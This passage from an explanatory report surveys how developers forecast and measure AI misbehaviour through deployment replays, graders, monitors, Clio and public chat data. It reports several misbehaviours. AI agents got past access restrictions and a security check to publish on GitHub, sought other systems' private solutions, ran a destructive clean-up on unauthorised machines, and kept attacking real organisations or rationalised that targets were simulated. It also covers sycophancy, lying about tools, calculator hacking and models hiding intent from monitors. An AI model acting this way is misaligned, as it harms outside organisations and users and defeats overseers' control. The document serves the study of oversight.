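*Deployment simulation* gives an unreleased model the openings of real past conversations and has it write the next response. The openings are sampled at random from production traffic, so failed searches and impatient users should appear about as often as in real use. The evaluator controls for context by changing only the model. The method is therefore well suited to testing the comparative claim about tools, that in the same conversations the new model misleads users no more often than the previous one did.

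OpenAI researchers published a forerunner in December 2025, the blog post *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. Williams and colleagues took most of their categories of misaligned behaviour from it, with slight changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) modestly describes the earlier research as having predicted whether true rates of misbehaviour would rise very significantly.

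### The five steps

The flooring conversation can illustrate the procedure that OpenAI published in June 2026.

1. *Sample.* The evaluator picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest. The flooring conversation would end with the user's request for a price and a total.
2. *Replay.* The new model writes the next response, including any searches, in an environment that imitates the real product.
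3. *Audit.* An automated audit looks through the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. *Forecast.* The evaluator adds any new kinds to the list and fixes a grader prompt for each. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast for real use.
5. *Check.* After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the evaluator reports how far off the forecast was.

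Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a replay in which model X continues conversations that users had with model Y. In 5.4 → 5.2, for example, GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations. If this replay is compared with GPT-5.2's record in real use, both the model and the environment differ, because GPT-5.2 worked in the real product and GPT-5.4 in an imitation of it. Comparing 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.2 → 5.2 removes the difference in environment, because both replays use the imitation.

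The new model writes one response per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If GPT-5.2 invented a flooring price two messages earlier, that price is still in the conversation GPT-5.4 responds to. The replay also can't show how users would adapt to the new model over a longer exchange. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

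### The GPT-5 study

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The researchers excluded traffic from business customers, developers, OpenAI employees and the coding tool Codex, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

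They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment, and nine were misaligned behaviours or signs of evaluation awareness. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last response in each conversation, but for the misalignment categories it also read the model's reasoning. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 was the main test.

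The researchers compared the simulation with two other ways of forecasting. One assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. To turn scores on these prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. With only three points behind each line, the forecasts could easily be wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line predicted 0.7 incidents per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 11.4.

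### Predicting the direction of change

Across nine categories and three releases, there were 27 changes in rate, 13 of them at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13, and the hard prompts 7. Both missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, which the simulation had predicted would be a fall. Three of the hard prompts' other five misses were in extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so they predicted no change.

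For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, both hard to distinguish from guessing. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives 92% in its key points as the simulation's success rate on error trends but omits that the figure covers only large changes. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got 84% of large changes right.

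Developers don't know before release which changes will turn out to be large, so it is more useful for them to know how often a *predicted* large change goes in the predicted direction. In the published rates for the same nine categories, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold about a dozen times, and the direction was right in all but two. Although the sample is small, the result is encouraging.

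### Predicting the rates

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation Hacking (asking for needless confirmation) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
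| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator Hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. With the invented ceiling of 100 per 100,000 from earlier, it would have correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would fail, while reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have predicted a pass. But the forecast for calculator hacking, which also misleads users about tools, was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the real rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

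OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Even a crude forecast can produce a high correlation here, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

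The formal comparison with the "nothing changes" forecast went against the simulation. For each category, the researchers scored a forecast p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where K of the N sampled responses showed the behaviour. A lower score means that the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the test gave no support for the hypothesis that it was better (p = 0.66). It won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold and in only 3 of the other 9. This makes sense, since last month's rate is hard to beat when little has changed and the replay adds errors of its own.

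This score depends mostly on common behaviours. Without the Fabricated Facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. Dropping a category after seeing the results would be illegitimate, but it is awkward that one category decides the comparison, especially since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes its grader as less precise.

### Which forecasts came before release

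The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, which made those forecasts stronger.

For each rival, the table gives the p-value for the hypothesis that the simulation does better. This is the probability that the simulation would do at least this well if the two were equally likely to do better in each category.

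| Forecasts | Against "nothing changes" | Against hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts OpenAI could have used to decide whether to release GPT-5.4 therefore didn't convincingly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues say that even the last figure, 0.047, should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Their appendix explains this, but OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered and doesn't mention the later correction.

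The April forecasts are still valuable because the researchers could not have adjusted them to fit the outcomes, and a better replay is a legitimate improvement. No one has yet tested whether OpenAI can produce forecasts this good in time for a decision.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the imitation behaves differently from the real product, or because GPT-5.4's users bring different conversations from GPT-5.2's. Once GPT-5.4 has users of its own, an evaluator can tell these apart by replaying their conversations with GPT-5.4 itself:

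forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

r(5.4) is the rate in real use. The first ratio compares two replays that differ only in where the conversations came from, so it measures the *prefix* error (the prefix is the part of the conversation the evaluator keeps). The second ratio compares a replay with real use of the same model, so it measures the *environment* error.

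Imperfect imitation of the real environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect imitation, their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The imitation alone must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the production version, which they have since corrected.

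This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve an imitation but nobody can collect next month's conversations in advance. But the two ratios can point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so an accurate forecast may be partly luck.

More recent conversations would probably reduce the prefix error. The median category varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broader coverage, but now think the latest traffic might have been a better choice.

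### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

Before GPT-5.1, OpenAI had no category for calculator hacking. When the researchers later used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, the automated audit flagged the behaviour, so the audit would have caught it before release. GPT-5.1 produced the calculator hacking in its own responses, so the older conversations didn't need to contain any.

Williams and colleagues rightly call this limited evidence about the audit's sensitivity, because it concerns one behaviour. According to OpenAI, that behaviour had the highest rate of any misalignment in the study.

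For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. An audit of real conversations after release found no new kind. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the researchers also had to assume that the audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared ten times or more.

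OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some reason to doubt an assumption of this kind. It describes a different monitor, which rates coding agents' misbehaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, the researchers removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3, where human reviewers mostly look. Reviewers may therefore miss an unfamiliar failure even when the monitor has flagged it.

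### Whether the model notices the replay

Williams and colleagues checked whether replays look less like tests than handwritten scenarios do. They showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own responses and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests. These tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming.

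GPT-5.2 judged whether a conversation was an evaluation mostly by obvious features of its format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for evaluations often involved school assignments or users trying out its abilities.

The researchers also read the model's reasoning as it wrote the responses. It considered whether it was being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real cases, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 0.12% of real cases and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

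In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model has to continue another model's conversations, and might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. One of the GPT-5.4 forecasts suggests that this was not a large problem. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it stated that it was in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 turns, compared with 2.2 in real use. These figures leave out any cases where it recognized an evaluation without saying so.

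### Imitating the tools

Suppose the search tool failed in the original flooring conversation. If the new model runs the same search, the replay should return the same error, but if it tries a different shop, the evaluator needs some way to determine what that shop's page would have contained. Giving the untested model access to live systems would solve this, but the model might then cause the damage the evaluator is trying to predict.

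Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, where a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that it could repeat the same results and the same failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
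- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

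Whether a judge can tell two endings apart depends on the judge as well as the endings. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tests, the judge was the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and the simulated ending won only 42% of the time. A sharper judge is only one possible explanation, because the models and tasks had also changed.

The rates of misbehaviour are better evidence. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks with simulated tools, its rates were close to those in real internal use, and just about within the margins of error. OpenAI sampled the employee tasks from those for which it had the complete state of the code, and these may have been easier to reconstruct than the rest.

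For a claim about tools, it matters most that the simulator copies their failures. If it supplied a plausible price whenever the real search would have failed, it would remove an interfering condition without anyone deciding to, and the forecast would be too favourable. The original conversation helps prevent this, but less so when the new model takes a very different path from the old one.

### WildChat as a public substitute

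Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

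That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates. But 95% of the forecasts were only within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so if an auditor forecasts 10 incidents per 100,000, the real number could plausibly be 1 or 100. About two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

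The forecasts were worst for the kind of behaviour covered by the claim about tools. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories as most relevant to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), including Lying About Tools and Calculator Hacking. Errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the rest. A few extreme cases may account for much of that figure, though, since the average error in the main study was far smaller. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

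Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Behaviours in which a model writes something its reasoning doesn't support are hard to grade without seeing that reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 check 10,000 responses from each model for misalignment. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published comparison that used Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial audit conversations. The two rankings of those 11 models were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97), though Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri comparison from release dates.

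They offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts and poor refusals. If the second is right, the agreement would not be evidence that WildChat can detect dangerous behaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, and the order changed in only 5 of 105 pairs of models. This suggests that the choice between those two judges makes little difference, but a judge from another company would have been a better check for favouritism.

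### What a forecast assumes

Deployment simulation estimates how often the developer's graders would flag the new model's next response in conversations that users had with the old model. The graders, the focus on only the next response, and the use of conversations with the old model can each separately make the estimate wrong.

Conversations with the new model may differ from the old ones. If the new assistant can order the flooring as well as price it, no old conversation will contain a request to place an order. World events, new tools and changes in privacy settings can also alter the mix of conversations. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden expansion in what a model can do. The four releases they studied were fairly similar models, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

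The graders may make the same mistakes before and after release. Checking a forecast with the same grader shows whether the replay was accurate. But if the grader misses half of all lies about tools both times, the forecast can still look perfect. The misalignment graders also need the model's reasoning to reveal what it is doing. Williams and colleagues think it generally does today, but that future models may reason less legibly, skip key steps or learn to hide their intent.

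Replay still cannot detect severe failures that are too rare for the sample, for the arithmetic reasons given earlier. The researchers suggest stratified sampling as a partial remedy, but admit that no reweighting would help if a failure depends on an ability that never comes up in old conversations. They recommend keeping adversarial tests for those failures.

A forecast also combines conversations with and without interference, so it can't settle a claim that covers only those without it. It would help to take the conversations that had a search error and rerun them with a working search, but Williams and colleagues did not do this.

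### Use in later releases

OpenAI first included forecasts of this kind in the GPT-5.4 system card, as a pilot. It estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000, and expected the real violation rate to be lower because other safeguards would intervene. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000. If the two figures came from comparable graders, the published forecast was too low, and so was the "improved" forecast of 36.5. OpenAI treated the pilot mainly as a way to detect serious deterioration, which is a reasonable use for forecasts with errors of this size.

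Seven weeks later, OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases" in the GPT-5.5 estimates. It also replayed employees' coding tasks and found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost entirely in minor ways. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi says the graph of these results is hard to read.

OpenAI never properly checked its GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT. By the time it published the GPT-5.6 card in July 2026, it had changed the replay software so much that it considered it infeasible to compare the forecasts fairly with real use. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future. Until it does, the fifth step is missing for that release, and nobody else can carry it out because the conversations are private.

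The GPT-5.6 card uses the cleaner method of comparing one replay with another. The researchers predicted that sexual content would be 40% more common than with GPT-5.5, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that false claims to have completed work would be about 30% less common. They tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. To check how well replays imitate real use, they replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

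For coding agents, the replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often, though still rarely, take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Monitoring of its use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, and when the model could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. The match between the replay and the monitoring is the best sign so far that the method works for agents, although some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using an early version of the same model.

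In September 2026, OpenAI reported a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra's monitorability is lower than Sol's, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer what the model is doing from its reasoning. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

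## Observing released models: measured rates and reported failures

Once people are using a model, its developer can count failures instead of forecasting them. In real use, people adapt to the model over many exchanges, and tool failures are real rather than simulated. The developer still has to decide whose conversations to examine and what counts as a failure, and a poor choice of either can hide serious problems.

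### Ways of watching real use

Developers measure how often a released model misbehaves by having a grader label a random sample of production traffic, as Williams and colleagues did to check their forecasts. The resulting rate applies only to the kinds of users in the sample, and that study's sample included no business customers. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on private conversations, but if the developer publishes its grading instructions, they can apply them to other conversations.

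A grader also counts only the kinds of failure that someone has described to it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to look for patterns nobody has listed. For each conversation, a model answers a question such as "what did the user ask for?" and leaves out private details. The system groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. A further check deletes any group whose summary still contains private information. Analysts then see the remaining summaries but not the conversations. In a trial on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

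Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for groups of seemingly harmful conversations that Anthropic's automatic safety filters rarely flagged. They found that the filters often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. Translation was an interfering condition that nobody had listed for the claim that, other things being equal, the filters catch explicit text.

Clio's published results leave out business customers and developers who use Claude through its programming interface. To protect privacy, they also leave out small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million contains about ten cases. With that minimum, Clio would drop them even if it put them all in one group. Anthropic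 lifts the minimum for safety investigations, whose results only a few staff can see, but Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour absent and is not useful for finding rare ones. Outsiders can try the method on public chats such as WildChat, but they cannot check what Anthropic found in Claude conversations.

Developers can also release a model to a few people first. In an A/B test, the developer gives some users the new version, usually chosen at random, and compares them with users who keep the old one. This suits a comparative claim because both versions are used in the same mix of real conversations. But a short test with few users misses rare failures and slow changes in how people use the model, and it covers only what the developer chose to measure. If the first users are the developer's own staff, the release leaves out customers. In either case, normally only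 the developer sees the full results.

### Rates in personal conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used Clio to estimate how often conversations with Claude could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on several scales from "none" to "severe".

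About 76 in 100,000 conversations had a severe potential for "reality distortion", for example because Claude confirmed a user's delusion. The researchers say *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user came to believe. They found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 48 in 100,000 conversations (95% interval 45 to 52), which they consider a likely lower bound.

The rates varied widely by subject. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. The overall average is therefore a poor guide for someone who mainly asks Claude about a failing marriage.

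With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small and would put the figure of 76 between 72 and 80. Labelling errors could easily be larger. In a separate check, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. If it lost severe ones at that rate, the true figure would be 86. False alarms would make the true figure lower. Only about 1% of the 110,233 rated conversations received the severe label for reality distortion, so a grader that wrongly gave this label to 1% of harmless conversations would produce about the same total even if none were severe.

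Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but 50 conversations are far too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise estimates, and they have published their grading instructions so others can apply them to other assistants.

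Roughly 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. The potential for harm rose with the user's vulnerability, so vulnerability is a good candidate for the list of interfering conditions. But the same model rated both vulnerability and potential for harm from the same transcript, so an alarming reply from Claude may have made the user seem more vulnerable. To find out whether vulnerability changes Claude's behaviour, an experimenter would have to vary the user's apparent state while keeping the request the same.

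OpenAI published figures on similar conversations in October 2025, after updating GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both estimates from real use and scores on deliberately hard cases. In the table, an undesired response is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, and all changes are relative to the GPT-5 version of 15 August.

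| Topic | Share of messages in real use | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Undesired responses to hard cases, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 65% | 73% to 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 23% to 9% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% to 3% |

For each topic, the hard cases were more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI had selected as likely to draw a bad response. On these cases, the relative falls were 89%, 61% and 94%. Like real use, the hard cases showed improvement on all three topics, but for two of them the improvement was larger than in real use. The comparison is rough, partly because the figure for self-harm in real use also reflects new safeguards around the model. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced that ChatGPT would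 route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, so a user in distress might not have been talking to the model they had chosen.

OpenAI published how much the rate of undesired responses in real use fell, but not the rate itself. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Multiplying the 0.01% of messages that suggest psychosis or mania by the 8% failure rate on hard cases gives 8 bad responses per million messages, but this estimate is unreliable because, as OpenAI warns, error rates on hard cases do not represent ordinary traffic. The published figures therefore support the claim that the new version is safer than the old one in these conversations, but they can't show that either version's rate of undesired responses stays below a given ceiling.

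OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite. The estimate is uncertain because a detector that catches most of these rare conversations will also flag many harmless ones. Ratings of the responses are also uncertain, because clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

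### GPT-4o and sycophancy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the pre-release tests had generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

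None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The A/B test covered real conversations, and sycophantic replies very probably occurred in them, but the company judged the replies by signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like flattery. Sharma and colleagues later found something similar with Claude, whose users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. Even a perfectly random sample of contexts is little help in detecting a failure if replies that show it are scored as good.

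Prolonged use was the main missing condition. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Compliments that are pleasant on the first day may become harmful after a month of personal advice.

OpenAI had also tested several changes to the model separately, including a new training reward based on users' ratings. Each had looked beneficial, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. If so, the changes interacted in a way that testing one condition at a time cannot reveal, though here the conditions were changes in training rather than features of a conversation.

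### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Tests made up of short exchanges could not have shown this. A random sample of real use includes some long conversations, but there may be very few if most conversations are as short as those in WildChat.

By October, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations based on real situations and likely to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them. This is good evidence that the newer models handle long conversations better, but because the test conversations were selected for difficulty, the figure doesn't measure how often safeguards fail in ordinary ones.

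Evaluators can easily mistake the effect of conversation length for weakening safeguards. Suppose an assistant misleads users in 1 of every 10,000 turns, however long they have been talking. It will mislead users in about 0.05% of five-turn conversations and about 1% of hundred-turn conversations. The rate per conversation is twenty times higher only because there are twenty times as many turns. To show that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, an evaluator has to compare rates per turn, or put the same request after five messages in some runs and after a hundred in others.

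Conversation length may also be a proxy for something else, such as signs of danger that are spread over many messages and look harmless individually. In a May 2026 follow-up, OpenAI described recognising this kind of risk as a difficult, long-term challenge. An assistant might handle a hundred messages about gardening well and still miss signs of danger spread over ten. A safety claim that excluded only conversations of more than fifty turns would then leave out some that the assistant handles well and cover some that it doesn't.

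### Agents that work for hours

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and published the results there. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve, and deliberately evaded a security check that had blocked it.

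The earlier tests lacked tasks long enough for this persistence to matter. They also relied, perhaps without anyone noticing, on models giving up at the first obstacle, which prevented failures and made a weak barrier look as good as a strong one. A claim such as "agents stay within their permitted environment" could therefore be true of the earlier models without showing that the barrier would hold against a more persistent model.

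OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole task instead of judging each action separately. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped them behave as intended. When the company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity.

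This replay shows that the safeguards work on known failures, which is weaker evidence than catching new ones would be. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. But it did not say how many tasks the model did in that time, so outsiders cannot use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Also, the users were OpenAI's own staff, whose tasks and supervision may differ from customers'.

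### Tests that were not isolated

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

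The tests asked Claude to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access. But Anthropic and the company that ran the tests had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet. This was a failure of shielding, because the testers believed the test was isolated from the real world when it was not.

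Three models were involved, and they behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems in four runs. In each, it eventually recognised that the target was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
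- An internal research model compromised one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

By Anthropic's account of the models' reasoning, believing that everything was a test made harmful actions more likely here. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The models' belief was also false, which shows that a model's idea of its situation can itself be an interfering condition. Two assistants with the same instructions and tools might act differently because one mistakes a real customer for a simulated one.

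The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios and found different evidence that their targets were real. To compare them properly, a tester would run each of the three models many times in the same scenario, on machines verified to be isolated.

### What a case can show

A single failure proves that the failure is possible in that context. It may also suggest which condition was responsible, but other features of the context could usually explain it as well. If an assistant invents a flooring price for an impatient user in the eightieth turn, after a failed search, the cause may be the conversation's length, the failed search, the user's impatience or chance. To help identify the cause, testers can start from that conversation and rerun it many times, changing each condition in turn.

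A case cannot show how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported. If N is the number of conversations, r the failure rate and d the share of failures that someone notices and reports, the expected number of reports is

reports = N × r × d

Suppose users have 10 million conversations and report 20 failures. The failure rate is 2 per 100,000 conversations if they report one failure in ten, but 200 per 100,000 if they report one in a thousand. Reports may also rise because a newspaper has told people what to look for, even if the failure rate hasn't changed.

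The value of d also depends on the kind of failure. A user who notices a made-up price has a reason to complain, whereas someone whose delusion Claude has confirmed may be grateful. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations received more favourable ratings than average when users had adopted false beliefs, and less favourable ratings when users later regretted acting on Claude's advice. Complaints would therefore be a particularly poor guide to how often users adopt false beliefs.

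In the Anthropic incidents, neither of the two organisations that the company managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the incidents might never have been reported. Outside records such as OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, make it easier to find reported cases but don't show how many went unreported. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts, so it could check Anthropic's count.

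Even if the count is complete, six runs out of 141,006, or about 4 per 100,000, is the rate in these tests, not the rate at which Claude attacks real organisations in ordinary use. In the tests, Claude was asked to attack something, ran without the usual safeguards and, in these six runs, was misinformed about the internet. Four of the six runs came from the same scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, so they carry less information than four independent incidents.

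### Revising the claim after a failure

Once a case reveals an unknown interfering condition, the developer can add that condition to the proviso. Suppose a developer claims that its assistant misleads users about its tools in at most 10 of every 100,000 turns, provided every tool works. A sample of 1,000,000 turns with working tools contains 150 misleading ones, or 15 per 100,000, so the claim appears to be false. An engineer then notices that 90 of the 150 came after the fiftieth turn of a conversation, although only 100,000 of the sampled turns were that late.

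| Turns | Number | Misleading | Rate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
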